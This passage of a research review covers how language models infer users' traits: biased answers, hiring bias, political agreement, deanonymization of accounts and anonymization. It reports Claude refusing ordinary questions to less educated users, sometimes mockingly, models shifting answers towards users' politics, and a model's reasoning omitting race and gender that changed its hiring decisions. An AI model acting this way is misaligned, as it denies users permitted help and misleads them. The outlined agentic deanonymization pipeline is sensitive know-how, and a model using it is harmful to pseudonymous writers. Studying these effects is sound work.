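| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 hardly changed. Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian but not for the more educated one. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, and of the two Americans, it did better for the less educated one. Researchers who only compare answers with and without a biography can therefore mistake the effect of adding any biography for an effect of education.

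Other biographies in the study also varied the user's command of English, and all three models did worst for users who were both less educated and not native speakers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with his interests in fishing, cars and folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

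Some of those replies are in broken English or a country accent and say that the speaker never learned such things at school. This suggests that Claude was sometimes continuing in the voice of the biography instead of answering the person it described. The biographies made this more likely because they were caricatures, including one that began with a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'".

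It is unclear whether current models still give such users less accurate answers, because later studies have tested something slightly different. The closest study, *Lost in Translation* (2026), varied the fluency of English prompts. The grammar of the replies stayed stable, but their organisation and vocabulary tended to match the prompt's. Someone who asks in weak English for help with an important email might therefore get a weaker email.

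Advice can change too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 with writing that implied the user's identity. Both models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and recommended lower starting salaries for older users with the same role and qualifications.

### Implicit personalization

Implicit personalization means adapting a reply to traits that the model has inferred but the user has not stated. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied how much of it comes from stereotypes. They note that the invented conversations used for Chen and colleagues' user-model dashboard already displayed stereotypes, so a probe trained on them can't separate a trait from the stereotypes about it. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their own probes only on introductions in which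 users stated a trait or said nothing about themselves.

They then built 14,000 conversations from templates. After the introduction, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B by reading the probe, asking directly ("What is my race?") and asking indirectly, for example for a story about the user's culture.

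When users had not mentioned their race, conversations about stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of users that Gemma's probe classified as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8%. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly, however, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. The probe may have detected only the topics, such as miso soup, but some replies to indirect questions also changed. For example, when asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

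Stating an identity helped but did not always prevent wrong guesses. When a user had stated one gender and then discussed hobbies associated with another, Llama's probe showed the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct this by steering the model towards the stated identity. When the user had stated nothing, they tried steering towards "no information", but the indirect answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often, so replacing a guess seems easier than removing it.

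A model may guess a user's gender even from questions that contain no stereotypical clues, as Panda and colleagues found in their DAIQ audit. To test whether this affects ordinary answers, they had models answer each question normally, then for a man and for a woman, and measured how far the normal answer was from the other two. It was slightly closer to the version for whichever gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the man's version and 0.96 from the woman's. This doesn't show that the model used a guessed gender when it answered normally, because the difference could also arise if a man's version of a technical answer is more typical of the training data.

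### Hiring decisions and an internal correction

In hiring, the user is an employer, and the identity that matters is the applicant's. Earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender almost eliminated bias in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such tests with real résumés, changing only the name. With a simple prompt, the open models' interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by at most two percentage points.

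Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture brought the bias back, even with the same instructions. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9 points. Any bias favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed the diversity language from Meta's description. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of applicants.

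The models' written reasoning did not reveal that an applicant's apparent race or gender affected their decisions. Changing one of these reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models while they read the résumés. For race, they found a direction u (a list of numbers of length 1) from the difference between the average activations for texts about Black and White people. They applied

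v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the model's activations at one token, v·u is their position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages are 2 and 6, so b is 4. Activations at 5.5 move down by 1.5, and activations at 3 move up by 1. Everything ends up at 4 along this direction and stays the same in every direction at right angles to it. The researchers made the same edit for gender, at every layer and token.

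The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1–0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The directions came from separate invented scenarios, yet the edit also worked when the only clue was that an applicant belonged to a college's alumni group. Without the edit, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, but an edit aimed at race and gender should not have closed a gap caused only by prestige, so this is good evidence that the models inferred something related to race and used it. Employers can't apply the edit to a commercial model unless the company gives them access to the model's activations.

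This bias is in the opposite direction from the one Hofmann and colleagues found. The models and tasks differ, but names and colleges are also more obvious signs of race than grammar is. Training against open prejudice may have changed how models respond to names and colleges but not to dialect.

### Agreement with the user's politics

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. The users revealed a view on one issue through small talk, then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and counted a reply as a refusal if it described both sides without taking a position. A control question about pineapple on pizza used a similar scale.

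The shift in the table is the estimated difference between answers to users with opposite views, counting only replies that took a position. It equals Timoneda's estimate for one step in the user's views times the number of steps between the extremes.

| System | Refused on abortion | Shift towards the user on abortion | Shift towards the user on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 | 5.1 |
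| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | no answers | 7.6 |

All six models agreed readily about pizza, so their restraint on abortion probably comes from how their developers trained them. GPT-5.5's shift is the most reliable of the abortion figures because the model nearly always answered. Its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative users. Claude's shift is based on only 65 answers. It differed more clearly in how often it took a position, which it did in 35% of replies to strongly conservative users and 3% of replies to everyone else.

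The systems also inferred a general ideology from these views. When users asked to be placed on a political scale, every system's estimates moved in the correct direction. Grok's answers about gun control changed with the user's view on abortion, although nobody had mentioned guns before. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for every user, but Grok moved towards the views of climate sceptics when talking to them.

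Some models respond more to a user's stated opinions and others to the user's identity. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or an opinion with no group attached. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), Llama 3.3 70B's answers differed by 4.6 points between left-wing and right-wing groups and by 10.3 between left-wing and right-wing opinions. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between groups, but they moved away from stated opinions. When a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's answers still moved 6.9 points to the right. The prompt described the analysis as being for a user with this background, which may have encouraged tailoring.

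Vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. The terms also carry different assumptions, so the models may have been responding to the question as well as to the person asking. When the researchers added user biographies instead, stated ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education.

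A model's answers can shift away from the politics a user is likely to hold. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, both models gave more conservative answers to factual questions when the user seemed Black than when the user seemed White. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so a model that guessed the user's politics from race and then agreed would have given more liberal answers to users who seemed Black.

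### When adapting to the user helps

A gap in a paired test can be acceptable. If the writer of the Edinburgh post asks how a heart drug works, clinical terms would suit a hospital doctor and plainer ones would suit the novelist in Toronto. Both answers could be good if they give the same facts and warnings, so it makes sense to score content separately from wording. Claude's refusals to the Russian villager fail on content because Claude answered the same questions for other users.

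Sometimes the content should change too, for example when a medicine is riskier for older people. But the change has to follow from the user's needs, and it is hard to see what need would justify sending older people to the doctor less often for the same symptoms. A wrong guess about the user also does more harm when it changes the content. A novelist mistaken for a doctor can ask for a simpler explanation of clinical terms, but may never notice that the model left out a warning.

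Stated preferences are a better reason to adapt, but adapting to them can still give users worse information. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models the same search results about the US midterm elections and varied one stored memory about the user. A memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made the models 33–39 percentage points more likely to cite it among their first three sources, which is roughly what the user asked for. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, though a user who distrusts newspapers may not want false information.

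Models can also adapt too little. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tested models on questions that mixed two languages, such as Korean and English. EXAONE and Qwen replied in nearly the same mix whether the user had limited, working or native proficiency in the second language, even though a beginner may struggle with a reply that suits a native speaker.

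## Assessing the privacy risk

Language models can expose personal information in three ways. They can repeat something from their training data, such as a phone number. They can infer a new fact from a text they are given, as when GPT-4 worked out that a Reddit user lived in Melbourne. They can also help someone link an anonymous text or account to a named person. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorised data. They reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from the past decade and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats.

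### Why deleting identifiers does not stop inference

Some models repeat personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, only a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

A model that produces a correct email address hasn't necessarily memorised it, though. If a prompt mentions Maria Rossi and her employer's website, the model can guess the address from the usual pattern. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three older models in 32 languages in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* The largest model completed about 1% of email addresses correctly, mostly when the preceding text already contained nearly all of the address. When the text contained few clues, the success rate fell almost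 to zero.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing addresses and phone numbers from the training data. A model could still infer that someone who mentions hook turns lives in Melbourne, because it only needs to know that hook turns are common there. Removing names from the text the model reads also leaves many clues, as Staab and colleagues found with Microsoft's anonymization tool.

Ordinary details can also identify a person when combined. Suppose the writer of the Edinburgh post is one of 10,000 hospital workers in the city, and mentions keeping bees, growing up in Cork and singing in a choir. If each detail fits one hospital worker in 20 and the details are independent, about one person fits all three. A tool that deletes names and numbers would leave all three details in.

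Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well masking names, places and similar terms protects people from being identified. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, then asked models with web search to name those people. When they masked these terms in a sample of interviews that the models could identify, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. This figure is high partly because only one of several models had to succeed, and because everyone in the dataset had a public web page to find.

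### Finding the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, could name the owners of online accounts. They chose 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew the users' real names. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and personal links but kept broader details such as institutions and interests.

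The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

Results on Reddit were more mixed. Of 25 people who posted in academic forums, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Of 36 who had asked for career advice in a software forum, it named 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. The researchers think career posts are harder to trace because many contain only generic talk about software once direct identifiers are removed.

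All of these users had made their identities public somewhere. Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI and published the interviews in December 2025 with some details redacted. These interviews are a more realistic test, because the participants' names were not available to check against. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work, and matched 6 of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author.

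Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified 9. It named two others, but the interviews contradicted what was publicly known about those people. Wen and Li later examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The researchers checked the matches themselves by comparing interviews with public records, and they may have missed some identifiable people. The rate is also low partly because a single interview contains much less information than years of posts. Still, it is a reason not to apply the 67% from Hacker News to people in general.

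Even a few matches can matter to the people involved. Li notes that some interviewees doubted their own technical skills or implicitly criticized their colleagues. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

### Extract, search, reason and calibrate

With an agent that searches the web, it is hard to tell how much the model contributes and how much the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method that works on fixed sets of accounts, in four steps:

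1. Extract: a model turns each person's posts into a short profile of their work, interests and other details.
2. Search: software converts each profile into an embedding and finds the closest candidates.
3. Reason: a model compares the closest candidates in detail and chooses the most likely match, or none.
4. Calibrate: the method ranks its proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen threshold.

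The researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They compared their results with those of an adapted version of a 2008 attack, in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings. The adapted version compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones.

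| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning step | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 45.1% figure represents about 445 correctly matched people, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong matches alongside them, so a few confident mistakes can change the result substantially. Elsewhere, the paper reports 33.0% for what appears to be the same method and number of candidates. Both figures are far above the older method's 0.1%, but that method could use only 332 possible attributes, while the model's profiles could include anything in the posts.

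One test compared the language-model method with the older one on 9,781 people who had posted in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one smaller one. It treated each person's two sets of posts as separate accounts and gave both methods a list of the films each account had discussed, with estimated ratings and dates. The language-model method found 8.5% of the matches at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, where the older method found none. People who had posted more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

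The last test split the Reddit histories of 5,000 people into earlier and later halves, with a year's gap between them, and added 5,000 other accounts as false candidates. The method ranked its proposed matches by comparing them in pairs and applying the Bradley–Terry model, which Wu and colleagues used to rank senators. It matched about a third of the people at 99% precision. Someone who switches to a new account may therefore be easy to follow if they keep writing about the same things.

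### More candidates and fewer true matches

A real search may involve millions of accounts. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. Extending this trend gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but these are rough guesses because the largest pool tested had only 89,000 candidates.

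Many people also have no second account to find. Let π be the share of accounts with a true match among the candidates, R the share of those that the method matches correctly, and W the share that it matches to the wrong person. Let F be the share of accounts without a true match for which it names someone anyway. Then

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, most accounts have no match, and these accounts produce most of the false matches, just as people without a rare trait produce most of a classifier's false alarms. Even so, Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their method without the pairwise ranking had a recall of about 9% at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match.

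That result is much less certain than it looks. With π = 0.0001 and R = 0.09, precision reaches 90% only if F is at most about one in a million. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match, so the method must have made no false matches among them at its strictest setting. But with no errors in 5,000 tries, the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the method's matches would be correct.

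Recall may be lower for ordinary users because the datasets favour people who are easy to identify. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of false matches to change less, since a method that abstains when a match is uncertain should also abstain on harder profiles.

### Lower cost or greater ability?

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models make it much cheaper to investigate who is behind a pseudonym, and that most pseudonymous users have relied on this being too expensive. They do not claim that models find clues a skilled investigator would miss. If an investigator needs three hours per account at $50 an hour, trying 1,000 accounts would cost $150,000, compared with $1,000 to $4,000 for the agent. A government might pay the higher price to find a few dissidents, but many more people could afford the lower one, including a stalker with a single target.

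Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found similar evidence when they repeated two famous attacks on anonymous data. One attack tries to identify a Netflix user among 1,000 from approximate ratings and dates for a few films. Given eight films, GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time and the hand-built 2008 method about 98%. Given two, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the older method 56–60% and Claude 4.5 53%. The models' main advantage was that nobody had to design a matching method for them.

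For the other attack, Ko and colleagues used search histories that AOL released in 2006. Journalists identified one of the users at the time. The researchers chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access identified 10 people from them. Once a history has a name attached, any searches about illness, debt or a family crisis can be linked to that person.

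None of these experiments timed a human investigator on the same accounts, so the saving in hours is an estimate. The cost argument explains results in which an agent reads a profile and looks up an employer, but it doesn't explain how Fable 5.2 identified who wrote unpublished reviews without any search. Few people, if any, know the work of thousands of researchers well enough to do that.

Memory may have helped in the searches too. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain all their results because the results improved with more reasoning. But Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning also helped a model recognise writers who were only slightly familiar to it. Wen and Li tested memory more directly by removing web search. Three open models still named 15–28% of the interviewees, while the best models with search named about 48%.

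A cheap search can also misidentify many people. At the Hacker News error rate, an agent given 1,000 accounts would name about 74 wrong people, and checking every name would use up some of the money saved. In Wen and Li's tests, keeping only the answers the model was confident about raised the precision of six search-enabled setups from 18–45% to 89–97%. Someone who acts on the names without checking them could still harm the people the model got wrong.

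### Age prediction and visa screening

Companies and governments already automatically infer information about the people behind accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It considers how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and the age they have stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the general topics of conversation may be another signal. The system therefore relies only partly on what people write.

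ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play if the system predicts that a user is under 18 or is unsure. An adult can remove the limits by giving a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. A wrong guess can therefore lead an adult to hand over more sensitive information than the chat contained.

OpenAI says that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate on either page. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with the teenage settings, but complaints are not a measure of how common this is. When the system defaults to the safer settings, it misses fewer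 teenagers but restricts more adults.

The stakes are much higher when the US government screens social media. In a *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three labour unions allege that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI to look for opinions they dislike, including criticism of Israel and of the Trump administration, among foreigners lawfully in the country. The unions quote a press report that, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke", AI helps to check what tens of thousands of people with student visas have posted on social media. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*, the government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas under this programme in 2025.

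The unions' claims about AI are allegations, and DHS describes one tool more narrowly. An unofficial copy of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists a system that the border agency has used since January 2025 to search social media for security threats and reasons to refuse entry. The system detects and translates text and recognises images, and officers review the results. The entry does not mention classifying opinions or give an error rate, and it lists pre-deployment testing as still in progress although the tool is already in use.

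Without an error rate, nobody outside the government can judge how many people the system wrongly flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 15,000 of the estimated 1.5 million foreign students in the United States by mistake. Sarcasm, quotation and missing context would probably cause many of the errors, as they do in stance detection. But greater accuracy would not remove the harm. The unions report that members have deleted posts, left leadership roles and stopped discussing certain topics. A more accurate system would give people with unwelcome opinions more reason to do the same.

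From 30 March 2026 the State Department extended its social media screening to still more types of visa, including those for religious workers and fiancés of US citizens, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026). In July a federal court suspended a separate policy aimed at people who worked in fields such as technology research, but the law firm Fragomen notes that the order left the general review of applicants' social media in place.

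### How the law treats inferred facts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An inference about someone's income is therefore personal data if the person is identifiable. Whether they are identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including the cost and time involved. If an AI agent can name an account's owner for a few dollars, text that once counted as anonymous may become personal data.

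The GDPR gives stronger protection to sensitive data, such as political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. An organisation generally can't process these without a specific justification, such as explicit consent. In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection can cover facts that a reader has to deduce. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the publication of officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, because it can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation.

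The same reasoning covers a model that infers a writer's politics from posts about housing. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The GDPR's list of sensitive data does not include age, income or location, although a stalker may care most about location. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it may not cover someone who privately profiles a neighbour.

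The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law gives people much more control over the data an organisation collects than over what it concludes from them. A person can correct a wrong address more easily than a prediction or an opinion. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for inferences that could invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify and inform important decisions. An organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. People could then challenge the result. No EU law grants this right in full. Under such a right, a company that restricted accounts based on predicted age might have to show how often its predictions were wrong.

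California's consumer privacy law addresses inferences more explicitly, counting them as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, such as preferences, attitudes or intelligence. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even those the business made itself or drew from public sources. The law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, so it does not apply to government screening or to private individuals using a chatbot.

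The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a leaked draft would have limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. The draft would still have protected a written statement such as "I am Muslim", but not a religion that a company inferred from someone's browsing habits. That change would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the European Commission dropped the change before publishing the proposal in November 2025.

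The published proposal still contained a narrower definition of personal data, under which data would count as personal only if the organisation holding it could identify the person. A forum could then have treated posts as non-personal if it had no reasonable means of identifying their authors, even if another company did. Cheap deanonymization would have made that exemption harder to claim. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that EU member states removed the new definition. On 21 October 2026, they agreed a position that keeps the existing one. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they also want new standards for pseudonymised data. The member states must now negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, and the current rules apply until any changes take effect.

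## Protecting writers from inference

The law gives people few ways to stop a stranger from pasting their posts into a chatbot, so writers also need protection that works on the text itself. The best-tested method uses one language model to rewrite a text until another can no longer infer the writer's traits. This protects writers much better than deleting names, but it removes some of what they wanted to say, and an agent with web search can still identify some writers.

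### Deleting names and places

The tests on Reddit comments showed that tools that mask names and places leave many other clues in a text. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) shows how dialect can be one of them, using an invented post by a school principal in Cape Town. The principal praises Belgian beer, mentions bottle stores and the coast, and says "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes". Microsoft's tool replaced "Belgian", "afternoon", "students" and "principal" with asterisks but left "yebo", and GPT-4 still guessed South Africa.

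Counting the clues a tool removes can also be misleading. Suppose someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and that they are now 25. Removing either statement removes half the clues, but the writer's age is still easy to work out from the other. Staab and colleagues therefore measure protection by whether a strong model can still infer the attribute.

### Guessing and rewriting in a loop

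Their own method, adversarial anonymization, uses a model's skill at inference to find the clues that need changing:

1. One model reads the text, tries to infer the chosen attributes and explains its reasoning.
2. Another model receives the text and those guesses, then removes the clues or makes them more general.
3. The first model tries again on the new version. The loop stops when it can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

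One round changed the principal's post as follows:

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Belgian beers | international beers |
| yebo | indeed |
| the Hoegaarden white ale | the white ale |
| a lazy afternoon by the coastal winds | a relaxing afternoon |
| Our bottle stores carry it | Local stores carry it |

After the rewrite, GPT-4 guessed the United States, Canada and Australia instead of South Africa. The new text still reveals that the writer is a school principal. It also keeps the phrase "not a mission to find", which is common in South African English, so a better reader might still guess the country.

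Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 profiles from PersonalReddit. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked the comments. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. Accuracy after five rounds was about ten percentage points higher when the rewriting model did not see the guesses. Accuracy was unlikely to reach zero, because more than a quarter of the labels concern sex and flipping a coin for those alone would get about 14% of all labels right.

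The loop hides precise locations better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 guessed 1.3% of the city labels correctly, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still guessed 46.1% of the country labels correctly. The loop would therefore help someone hiding from a stalker more than someone hiding which country they live in.

Fifty people also rated samples of the rewritten texts. They would have used 93% of the loop's versions in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones. However, their rating of how well the loop preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some details are essential to a post. For example, someone asking how to sleep after night shifts has to mention the shifts. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) criticises most existing methods for ignoring what the writer is trying to communicate.

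Five rounds with a small open model cost about $0.002 per comment. Writers can also run such a model on their own computers instead of sending the original text to a company. Staab and colleagues found that all the local models they tested protected privacy better than the masking tool did. But *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that methods like theirs can badly damage a text when a small model does the rewriting.

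### Writers editing their own text

Many people would rather edit a post themselves, but they first have to notice what it reveals. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 people in the United States could do this. Each participant read four short texts from SynthPAI, each chosen to reveal one attribute, and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. On average, they recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They recognised location 67% of the time but occupation only 21%. They also often expected a model to infer attributes that the text did not reveal.

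The researchers then told the participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to hide that attribute by rewriting the text. They gave ChatGPT the same task and tested Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information and replaces it with a placeholder or makes it more general.

| Who or what rewrote the text | Attribute successfully hidden |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
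| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using general terms | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of texts in which it found something to change. Its developers designed it to remove stated facts, not to prevent inference, so this is a hard test for it. ChatGPT was told which attribute to hide and still failed half the time, but it had only one attempt and a simple prompt.

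The participants mostly paraphrased, which often left the clue in. In one text, a taxi driver says that after turning 30 they got more respect from people for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still suggested the job, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. Another text described a ghost in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT called it "a famous palace" but left in the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so the location was still clear. A participant hid the location by writing about a local ghost story and an executed man.

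In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deleting details 63%, and using more general terms, such as "degree" instead of "MBA", 67%. The researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of successes and failures, so the figures are useful only for comparing strategies.

These participants edited invented posts by strangers. People might know their own giveaways better, or might find them harder to see because they are familiar.

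### When AI rewriting removes a writer's style

A writer can remove the clues to age or location and still have a recognisable style. Ordinary AI editing makes that style harder to recognise, even when nobody intends it to. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) had a small Qwen model rewrite messages for clarity and professionalism, then tested whether LUAR, the style-embedding model, could still match them to their authors. LUAR's accuracy fell from 82% to 15% on posts by 50 bloggers and from 71% to 19% on work emails. On news articles it barely changed, from 71% to 70%, because each journalist covered a particular subject.

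That protection is weaker against other methods. An n-gram classifier, which can also use topic words, was still right about 43% of the time on the rewritten blog posts. Given eight or more rewritten posts by the same person, LUAR could pick that person out of 20 bloggers about half the time. Both methods were trained only on unedited writing, so an investigator who also had AI-edited samples might do better. In the tests on named authors, current models could also recognise many well-known writers after a paraphrase.

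Correcting only spelling and grammar had a much smaller effect. When asked to preserve the author's voice, the model still removed most of the style that LUAR relied on. This is useful for someone writing under a pseudonym, but someone who wants to sound like themselves may lose their voice without noticing.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish texts by people who had separately reported their age, politics, personality and other traits. They then used classifiers trained on unedited texts to infer these traits from the polished versions. Polishing lowered the F1 score for political affiliation from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.49. Age group was the only trait for which the score fell almost to chance, from 0.35 to 0.26, where random guessing would score 0.24.

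The errors were systematic, with the classifiers more often labelling authors as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic after rewriting. Polishing a text may therefore give readers a false impression of its writer instead of hiding who the writer is. For example, a program that infers politics could label a Republican as a Democrat after a chatbot tidies up their post.

Rewriting also removes evidence that psychologists use. In the original texts, people's openness scores were linked to how often they used long words, but after rewriting the link was no longer statistically significant. Sourati and colleagues worry that signs of depression or suicidal thoughts could also become harder to detect, though they did not test this.

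This kind of polishing also keeps most of the content, including clues such as a mention of hook turns. Staab and colleagues found that only having a model paraphrase Reddit users' text barely reduced what GPT-4 could infer about them.

### Publishing interviews and other data

Anyone releasing interviews has to protect every participant while keeping the details that make the interviews useful. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well different methods do this on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews. These were unusually hard cases because an agent had already found the likely interviewee in each one. The researchers measured how much research content each method kept by checking whether a reader could still recover a fact about the interviewee together with a related finding.

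Their own method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to look for details that could identify the person, beyond the usual list of attributes. It then masks the risky passages, generates several replacements for them and chooses the version that reveals the least. The table shows the range across three search agents.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
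| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite with a short prompt | 11–18 | 87% |
| One rewrite with a detailed prompt | 23–33 | 97% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| DP-MLM, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |
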